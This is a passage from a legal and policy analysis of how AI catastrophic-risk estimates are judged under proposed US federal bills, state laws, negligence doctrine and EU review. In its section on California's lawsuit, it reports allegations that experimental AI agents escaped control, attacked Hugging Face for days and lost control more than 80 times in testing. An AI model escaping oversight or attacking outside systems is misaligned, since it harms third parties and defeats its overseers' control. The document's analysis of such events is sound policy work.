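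A right to publish the conclusion is less useful when the methods are unsettled. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so it is too early to talk of "auditing" in the usual sense. A financial auditor can give a one-line opinion because readers know which rules the auditor applied. An AI evaluator's reasoning is part of the evidence, and other experts need to see it. Where secrecy is justified, a legislature could at least let a second evaluator or a regulator read the unredacted report.

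The hardest choice is whether to hold evaluators liable for errors. If they can be sued whenever a disaster follows a low estimate, they will give high estimates or stop giving them. Credit-rating agencies reacted similarly in 2010, when Congress made them liable as experts for ratings quoted in the documents for new securities. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, sales of some securities stalled, and the market regulator quickly allowed issuers to leave the ratings out.

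An evaluator with complete immunity would risk little by pleasing its client. A workable rule would punish conduct that a court can establish, such as hiding a test result, inventing data or concealing a conflict of interest, and would protect honest estimates that turned out badly. An evaluator that put a risk at 1 in 1,000 may have been right even if the disaster happened the following week. But if its own tests had pointed to 1 in 10 and it left them out of its report, a court could hold it liable whether or not the disaster happened.

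## Who would decide under the federal proposals

Two federal proposals of 2026 define a catastrophe much as California's SB 53 does, but they differ on who would judge its likelihood. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model and defend the decision afterwards, while a draft by Anthropic would require the Secretary to convince a federal judge first.

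Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. It had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Anthropic was showing its own draft privately to congressional offices until Politico published it on 16 October.

### Three tiers of developer

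The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
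| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If new training methods let a company build a dangerous model with computing power below the thresholds, only Congress could bring that company under the law.

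The bill would also bring back a kind of report that state legislators dropped. Any unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt.

### Licensed evaluators

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license evaluators after examining their proposed methods and their independence from the AI industry. Each very large developer would choose its own evaluator. At least every six months, the evaluator would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a softer version before the Under Secretary saw the report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding.

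The Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified failed the bill's safety standard, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had ignored an adequate recommendation. But after a catastrophe, victims could sue the evaluator only over death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

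### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The evaluator judges whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This comes closer than any state law to requiring an estimator to calculate expected harm.

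Suppose a model brings benefits worth $1 billion a year, and the feared event is a cyberattack costing $5 billion. If the yearly chance of an attack is 3%, the expected harm is $150 million and the model passes. If the attack would cost $50 billion, the expected harm is $1.5 billion and the model fails. At a yearly chance of 0.1%, the attack would have to cost more than $1 trillion for the model to fail. The result can therefore depend on the estimate of benefits as well as the probability, and the developer has a strong incentive to estimate the benefits generously.

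The definition doesn't specify whether benefits include the developer's own profits, how to compare deaths with money, or what period to count. It compares only totals, so a model with $10 billion in benefits and $1.5 billion in expected harm passes even if a $2 million filter would remove most of that harm. The standard also allows more danger from a more useful model, and the most capable models are likely to be both useful and dangerous. The Under Secretary could address some of these problems in the rules on assessments, which the bill requires within 180 days.

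### The Secretary's emergency power

Evaluators could not stop a model themselves. That power would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, and a case would go through these steps:

1. An evaluator that finds a model failing the standard in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides that the risk is too imminent to wait.
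3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but may also choose the hearing officer.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding.
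5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge can set it aside only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.

The Secretary's order could shut a model down or restrict only certain users, certain uses, or versions that lack a particular safeguard. A developer that broke an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

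No court could review a provisional order until a final one existed, except on constitutional claims. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, the developer could lose six weeks of business without a judge examining the evidence. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, which would limit the developer's losses but not reverse them.

### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act's list is longer and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as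 well as murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting without meaningful oversight.

The draft also relies on independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and that the department could never set standards for them.

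Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce. As Bot Mutiny describes the draft, the 72 hours start when the evaluator completes the assessment, so an evaluator that discovered the danger in the second week of a ten-week review could apparently wait until the end to report it. The FRONTIER Act also sets a 72-hour deadline, but it starts when the evaluator determines that the risk exists.

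To block the model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public.

### What "imminent" means

Both texts use the word "imminent", which SB 53 leaves out of its definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so the Secretary could argue that any model with a material chance of causing a catastrophe already poses an imminent risk. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant, and judges generally avoid such readings of statutes.

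In everyday use, "imminent" means about to happen, and few people would use it for an attack with a 3% chance of happening within a year. If that risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of an attack is about 1 in 400 in the next month and about 1 in 1,700 in the next week.

American workplace safety law has a definition between these two. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement process could remove it. This definition suits AI better, because the last chance to prevent a harm may come long before the harm. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. If the model would help someone build a biological weapon two years later, the government might have to act before release, and a judge who took "imminent" to mean "soon" would have to refuse to let it.

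### One dispute under both texts

Suppose an evaluator tells a very large developer that its model has a 3% chance of materially contributing, within a year, to a single cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage. The developer's staff put the chance at 0.1%, and both estimates are honest.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator starts with the benefits test. If the benefits are worth $1 billion a year and the attack would cost $5 billion, the model passes under both the evaluator's and the developer's estimates, and the evaluator has no duty to refer it. If the attack would cost $50 billion, the model fails under the evaluator's estimate but passes under the developer's. The evaluator's estimate is the one used at this stage, so the developer has to either persuade the evaluator to change it or accept better safeguards.

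If the evaluator also considers the risk imminent, the case goes to the Secretary, who may believe either side. If the Secretary accepts the 3% estimate and suspends the model, the Secretary must defend the order at the hearing. In court, the developer would then have to show that the Secretary acted unreasonably, which is hard when a licensed evaluator's report supports the order. If the Secretary believes the developer, the evaluator cannot appeal.

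Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator must first decide whether a 3% risk over a year counts as imminent. If it decides the risk isn't imminent, it doesn't have to file a 72-hour report. If it does report, Commerce has to persuade a judge that the risk is real, large enough and imminent. The judge doesn't have to give the 3% estimate any special weight, and the model stays available unless the judge orders otherwise.

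The judge must then consider the harm of blocking the model. Suppose a month's suspension would cost the developer and its users $100 million. If the chance of an attack is 3% a year, the expected harm over a month is about $13 million for a $5 billion attack and $127 million for a $50 billion one. Even a judge who accepted the evaluator's estimate could therefore refuse to block the model over the smaller attack, and would face a close decision over the larger one.

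| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the evaluator | Under Secretary of Commerce | Nobody; evaluators certify themselves |
| Who can stop the model | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge |
| Who must persuade whom | The Secretary must support the order at a hearing; the developer must then persuade a judge that it was unreasonable | Commerce must persuade a judge |
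| The model during the dispute | Suspended or restricted once the Secretary issues an order | Available until a judge blocks it |
| Where benefits count | In the evaluator's assessment | In the judge's decision |

The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum probability for a "material" or "imminent" risk, does not define "adequate evidence" and gives no method for choosing between conflicting estimates. The Secretary must apply any methods the department has published for such findings, but does not have to publish any. Neither Hashim nor Bot Mutiny reports a minimum probability in Anthropic's draft. Under both texts, the choice between estimates of 3% and 0.1% would depend on whom the decision-maker found more convincing.

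### The argument over Anthropic's draft

According to Hashim, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Gujarat experiment with factory auditors supports his prediction. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, since its evaluators also depend on developers for work, but to a lesser degree because they can lose their licences.

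Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft tells the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. A judge would hear about that harm anyway, because Commerce has to prove the risk. But the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress left out the second harm on purpose, and that argument would help them most when the probability of harm was low.

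Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, compared the blocking power to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects the comparison because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He adds that even in workplace cases, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down at once and argue about it later.

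Mowshowitz also points out that the evaluator a company picks may be the government's only source of information inside that company. This is the most serious practical objection, because a lenient evaluator would leave Commerce with little evidence to show a judge, and the judge would give Commerce's own opinion no extra weight. Strict court review is much easier to justify when the government has good access to the facts.

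In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Cimino described the draft as a translation of Anthropic's policy framework for a few congressional offices that does not include everything the company would like to see in law. He wrote that the casualty and damage thresholds came from California law and conceded that it was probably time to reconsider them. He argued that the power to block models is substantial enough to need protection against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it should. He offered no new wording on that point. Hashim, one of the draft's harshest critics, says its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

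Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes principles for legislation and rejects the idea that AI carries a "fixed, random probability of disaster", arguing that the size of the risk depends on how companies build the technology and how societies govern it. If so, an estimate such as 3% is incomplete until the evaluator specifies which safeguards it assumes. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were poorly received outside the company.

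On 7 December Amodei said he had not read the draft text. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said some congressional offices had asked for the text and his team had gone beyond its intended task. He acknowledged mistakes in the process. His statement makes it harder to tell which parts of the draft the company still supports.

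### The case for going to a judge first

Anthropic had reasons to fear an official with emergency powers. When it published its policy framework in June, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The Trump administration also sent Anthropic an export control directive, which led the company to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. Mowshowitz, who favours quick shutdowns, called the government's handling of Fable 5 terrible and ad hoc. He takes the potential for abuse seriously, especially the abuse of threats.

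A Secretary with the power to suspend a company's main product for six weeks might never have to use it. A private warning could be enough to win concessions on an unrelated matter, and no court would see the warning. The threat would be much weaker if the Secretary had to prove the danger to a judge first.

But Anthropic's draft would not have prevented the export control directive. Cimino wrote that it leaves the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. The FRONTIER Act would protect developers better on this point. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. Officials could get around this by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as access by a foreign government.

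Legislators could combine the two designs by letting the Secretary suspend a model immediately and requiring a judge to examine the evidence afresh within a week. A mistaken or malicious order would then suspend a model for days instead of weeks, and a dangerous model would not stay available while lawyers prepared their case.

### What would happen to state law

Both texts would pre-empt (override) state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. California could argue that duties it adopted in 2025 are not "new" and so are not pre-empted.

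States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas. A ban on releasing a model doesn't clearly fall within those areas either. A state might therefore be able to revive a ban like the one in SB 1047, but not to require developers to disclose the risk estimates that would help enforce it.

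An earlier version of the proposal had a time limit, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill has none.

Anthropic's draft would pre-empt much the same laws and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a court order against a model harder to get than it is now. The draft is also hard to reconcile with the company's June framework, in which Anthropic (2026) wrote that courts should interpret any pre-emption narrowly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the states. Cimino conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the company wanted states to keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and rules on a developer's ability to shut down its models.

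Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Hashim, argued that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time. The FRONTIER Act does this better than Anthropic's draft, because the Under Secretary would review the requirements for safety frameworks every year. Under the draft, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

### Where the proposals stand

Neither text is law. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, was pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January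 2027 will expire and would have to be reintroduced.

In September Semafor described a rival bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only one with a chance before 2027. Newsquawk relays a Punchbowl report that the three had nearly agreed on a text when disagreements with Anthropic delayed them. Anthropic wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. That objection suggests the limits on Commerce in Anthropic's draft were deliberate, even if its staff went too far elsewhere.

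## Challenging an estimate after the fact

People challenge a risk estimate after the fact because harm has happened and the estimate looks too low, because no harm has happened but a regulator thinks the estimate was unreasonable, or because the developer appears to have stated it dishonestly. These disputes have different challengers and rules of proof, so a developer can win one and lose another over the same estimate.

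| Dispute | Who can bring it | What the challenger must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Harm happened and the estimate was low | Victims, or a state attorney general under general law | In negligence: a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage |
| Nothing happened, but the estimate was unreasonable | In the EU, a national authority or the Commission; in California and New York, the attorney general, in limited cases | A breach of a specific legal duty, without any damage |
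| The developer stated the estimate dishonestly | An attorney general or an EU authority; investors, if the statement was in a securities filing | A materially false or misleading statement |

In American civil cases, the challenger normally has to show that its version is more probably true than not.

Victims cannot sue under the state laws on frontier models. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, according to the text in AGORA, and the insurance publisher IRMI reports that New York's amended RAISE Act creates no private right to sue. Both laws leave other legal rights intact, so an injured person can still sue for negligence. A developer in New York can still argue that someone else, such as the attacker, was responsible.

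### Negligence and the Hand formula

A defendant is negligent if it failed to take reasonable care, judged by what it knew or should have known before the injury. The harm must also have been foreseeable. Courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact course of events. Lawyers therefore argue about how to describe the harm. "A model under test attacks an outside computer" is much easier to foresee than "hundreds of copies of a model attack one particular company for two and a half days".

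In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand wrote the test of reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden (cost) of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury without it and L is the loss.

Suppose a model was in use for a year, and spending $5 million on six more weeks of testing would have let its developer prevent a cyberattack that cost $2 billion.

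| Probability of the attack in that year | Expected loss | Was skipping the tests negligent? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (developer's estimate) | $2 million | No |
| 1 in 400 | $5 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 100 (victims' expert) | $20 million | Yes |

Even if the parties agree on the cost of testing (B) and the size of the loss (L), the verdict depends on whose probability estimate the court accepts. The break-even probability is B divided by L. If the tests would have caught only half of attacks like the one at issue, they would have been worth half as much, and the break-even probability would double to 1 in 200.

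The formula is harsh on developers when losses are very large. If the attack had cost $50 billion, the break-even point would be 1 in 10,000, and the developer would be negligent on its own estimate of 1 in 1,000. It would then do better to argue that the tests would not have found the problem. But few companies could pay $50 billion in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer less reason to prevent the worst disasters than the formula suggests.

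### How knowing the outcome changes the estimate

A court applying the formula must work out how likely the attack looked before it happened. Hindsight bias makes this difficult because people tend to judge an event more foreseeable once they know it happened.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias on 76 Stanford undergraduates. Each heard about 30 minutes of recorded testimony, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 each winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%, and the students were told this threshold.

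One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing and had to decide whether to hire the operator. A second group heard it as a trial held after the city had declined to hire anyone and a flood had damaged a bakery. This group had to decide whether the flood had been likely enough beforehand for the city to be liable. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out.

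| Group | Share who thought the precaution was necessary |
|---|---|
| Planning hearing | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Trial | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| Trial with the judge's warning | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

Most people at the trial therefore condemned a decision that three quarters of the planners had made, and the judge's warning made almost no difference.

A witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8% of them, though never as high as the new bridge. This was close to the legal limit of 10%, so a small shift in judgement was enough to move someone across it. Among students who thought the operator necessary, the average estimate was about 16% at the hearing and 18% at the trials, a difference that could easily be chance. The outcome mainly changed how many students gave estimates above 10%. The researchers acknowledge that the students may have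 chosen a verdict first and then a number to match.

The sample was also small, so by a simple calculation the true gap between the planners and the ordinary trial group could be anywhere from about 8 to 59 percentage points. The students decided alone instead of deliberating as a jury. Nobody told those at the trial that the bakery had to prove its case, which may have made them more willing to find the city liable.

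Later studies found the same effect, including one of professional judges. The Jury Expert describes an experiment by Reid Hastie and colleagues in which people who did not know the outcome put the chance of an accident at 34% on average, while those who knew it had happened put it at 59%. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case in 2016, either with or without its outcome. Those who knew the outcome rated the harm as more foreseeable and found negligence more often. Most of the judges were fairly new to the job, with one to eight years of trial experience, and earlier studies of judges had given mixed results.

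The German judges showed the bias when they rated the chance of the particular harm that had occurred, but not when they rated the chance of harm in general. This might be a reason for courts to ask about the general kind of harm, though the researchers are more cautious because judges who knew the outcome may also have had it in mind when they answered the general question.

These experiments cover fairly likely events. For an AI catastrophe, the dispute may be over whether the probability was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. If hindsight roughly doubles probability estimates, as in Hastie's study, it would rarely decide a dispute that wide. But it may distort small probabilities much more, since a jury may find it hard to accept that something it just saw on the news had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening.

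### Remedies for hindsight bias

Kamin and Rachlinski report that earlier studies failed to reduce hindsight bias by asking people to concentrate harder, paying them for unbiased answers or warning them about the bias. The technique with the best record is to make people consider how the same facts could have led to a different result. In the successful experiments, people had to state reasons or list supporting facts for the other outcomes, whereas the students in the Duluth trial only had to imagine them. A court could have jurors write such reasons on the verdict form. In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) is more hopeful about instructions and describes one for jurors as promising.

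A court could also hide the outcome by splitting the trial, so that one jury judges the precautions before hearing about the accident. This is rarely practical, because jurors can guess from the fact that there is a trial that an accident happened. It is probably impossible in Germany, where the harm is part of the offence of negligence.

It is easier to hide the outcome from an expert witness, who would receive only the information that the defendant had at the time. A court could give the expert risk files from five developers, with the names removed, and ask for an estimate of the risk in each. Four of the files would be for models that caused no harm. This could work for a faulty medical assistant that few people have heard of, but it would fail for a catastrophe that everybody knows about.

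A court should sometimes take the outcome into account. *Finding Error* argues that an accident can be good evidence of what the defendant knew, if the defendant was in a position to know the risk and now has a reason to hide it. Suppose a court thinks it equally likely that a developer privately put the yearly risk of an attack at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. If the private estimate was accurate, an attack within the year is 100 times more likely under the higher figure. After an attack, the court should therefore be about 99% sure that the developer's figure was 1 in 10. If the court had initially thought there was only a 1% chance of this, it should now be about 50% sure.

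This reasoning is sound, but it uses the outcome only to infer what the developer believed. A court that has the developer's actual estimate in a dated file has much less to infer. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes judges' approach to outcome information as "scattershot".

### Rulings on chatbots

Courts have begun to consider whether the harm done by a chatbot was foreseeable. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia pursue most of her claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before he died by suicide. The judge accepted that, on the facts Garcia alleged, the company had created a foreseeable risk of harm by releasing the app. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

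On 19 May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a lawsuit by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely said he was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI could foresee errors of this kind and warned users about them, but the judge found no negligence, partly because Walters had not shown what a careful company would have done differently. Even with a probability and a loss, the Hand formula cannot be applied without a precaution whose burden can be compared with them.

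Many more cases are pending. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September it asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states filed separate suits in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so the suits are closer to one legal argument than to eight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the eight states want penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Texas has also sued, over ChatGPT's harmful advice and its appeal to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Courts may disagree about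 what OpenAI should have foreseen.

### False statements under state law

SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances".

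Suppose a developer publishes a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year:

- If its staff believed the figure and had good evidence for it, the statement is exempt, even if a catastrophe follows.
- If they believed it but had used one outdated test and ignored a colleague's estimate of 1 in 50, the attorney general could argue that the figure was misleading and unreasonable.
- If they privately thought the risk was 1 in 50, the statement was not in good faith.

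The legislators did not specify who has to prove the exemption. Courts usually put that burden on the party that claims it.

An estimate is an opinion, which makes it harder to prove false than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about securities filings, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not untrue just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if it omits important facts about how the speaker reached it. If California's courts followed that approach, a developer that published "1 in 1,000" would be safer if it also disclosed the test it had used and the dissenting estimate. An estimate of only "low" would be harder to challenge, because an attorney general would first have to prove what "low" meant.

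The ban is also the main way to challenge an unreasonable estimate when nothing has gone wrong, because carelessness is not a violation in itself. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that makes a forbidden statement, breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident, or fails to publish or send a required document. A developer that makes a poor estimate, describes it accurately and follows a weak framework has done none of these.

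California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments reduced it from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold for the "large" category. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban on misleading statements but not to the penalty. From January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for the same four kinds of breach.

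### California's case against OpenAI

The first big state case about a loss of control over AI relies on older law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August 2026 after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. He then demanded documents (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

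The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still come in indirectly, because unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice. One possible reason for the omission is that SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone.

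Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company misled the public by promising secure testing and constant monitoring.

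One of his stronger claims is that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. If he can prove it, he will show what the company could have known at the time. He also writes that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents bear on foreseeability only if many of them came before the attack. Later ones are relevant to whether the danger continues, and so to whether a court should order changes, but a jury could easily treat all 80 as warnings that the company ignored.

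Bonta also claims that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by withholding details of other incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). That reply may help show that other developers took similar precautions, which is relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care. But it is a weak argument that the danger was unforeseeable, because a danger common to the whole industry is easier to foresee.

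*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI violated SB 53. The group says OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its new Astra models. If that is right, the attorney general would only have to compare what OpenAI promised with what it published, without arguing about probability.

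### The suit that quotes company leaders

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want a court order to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Like California, they rely on unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They point to past incidents as well as future harm.

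Much of the Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) turns the companies' own warnings against them. The nonprofits quote:

- Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world";
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in 2025 put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%;
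- Elon Musk, who has said that AI has the potential for "civilization destruction";
- a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity";
- Anthropic's amended securities filing of 10 November, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

American courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it. These statements would make it very hard for the companies to claim that nobody could have foreseen a catastrophe, but they vary in quality. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, so it is not an estimate of the risk from any OpenAI model. A securities filing is more carefully worded, but companies use these filings to list every danger they can think of, because investors can sue over the ones they leave out.

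Amodei's 25% is the only number in the list, and it lacks most of what a legal estimate needs. He did not define "really, really badly", give a period or say how much of the risk came from Anthropic. The nonprofits also have to show what a court order would achieve. If the risk is 25% when all developers are working and 20% when these five stop and others continue, the order would reduce the risk by five percentage points. A court should weigh that reduction, which could still justify a very burdensome order, but none of the quotations gives a figure for it.

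The nonprofits may lack standing to sue, because a private plaintiff can use California's unfair competition law only if it has lost money or property as a result of the practice it is challenging. An organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it had to spend resources responding to the defendant's conduct, but this is easier to show for past incidents than for a catastrophe that has not happened.

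If the quotations help the nonprofits win, other executives will have a reason to stop giving probabilities in public. SB 53 creates an opposing incentive, because a large developer whose leaders privately expect a 25% chance of disaster could be in trouble for publishing a summary that calls the risk negligible. A company is safest if its public, internal and regulatory estimates agree.

### Fines and judicial review in the EU

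EU authorities can fine a company for failing to assess or reduce a risk as the AI Act requires, even if no harm has occurred, up to the limits of 3% or 7% of worldwide turnover described earlier. A company that gives a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. The Act has no good-faith exemption like California's, but when a national authority sets a fine, it must consider whether the violation was intentional or negligent. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. An honest and careful estimate that proves wrong should therefore not lead to a fine, although the Commission can still order the provider to add safeguards.

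A company that disagrees with the Commission can go to the EU's courts. When a decision depends on a complex technical judgement, the judges look for a "manifest error". They check whether the facts were accurate, whether the Commission considered all the relevant evidence and whether that evidence could support the conclusion. They do not substitute their own estimate. If the Commission put a model's yearly risk at 1 in 100 and the company put it at 1 in 1,000, the Commission would win as long as its figure was properly reasoned. The judges have more power over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

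A regulator can still lose under this kind of review. In 2022 the EU's General Court struck down the classification of certain powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. The expert committee behind the classification had relied on a rat study and calculated how much of the rats' lungs the particles filled, using the density of single particles. But the particles clump together, and the clumps take up more room. The judges held that the committee had left out a relevant factor, without having to decide how likely the powder was to cause cancer. The Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2025.

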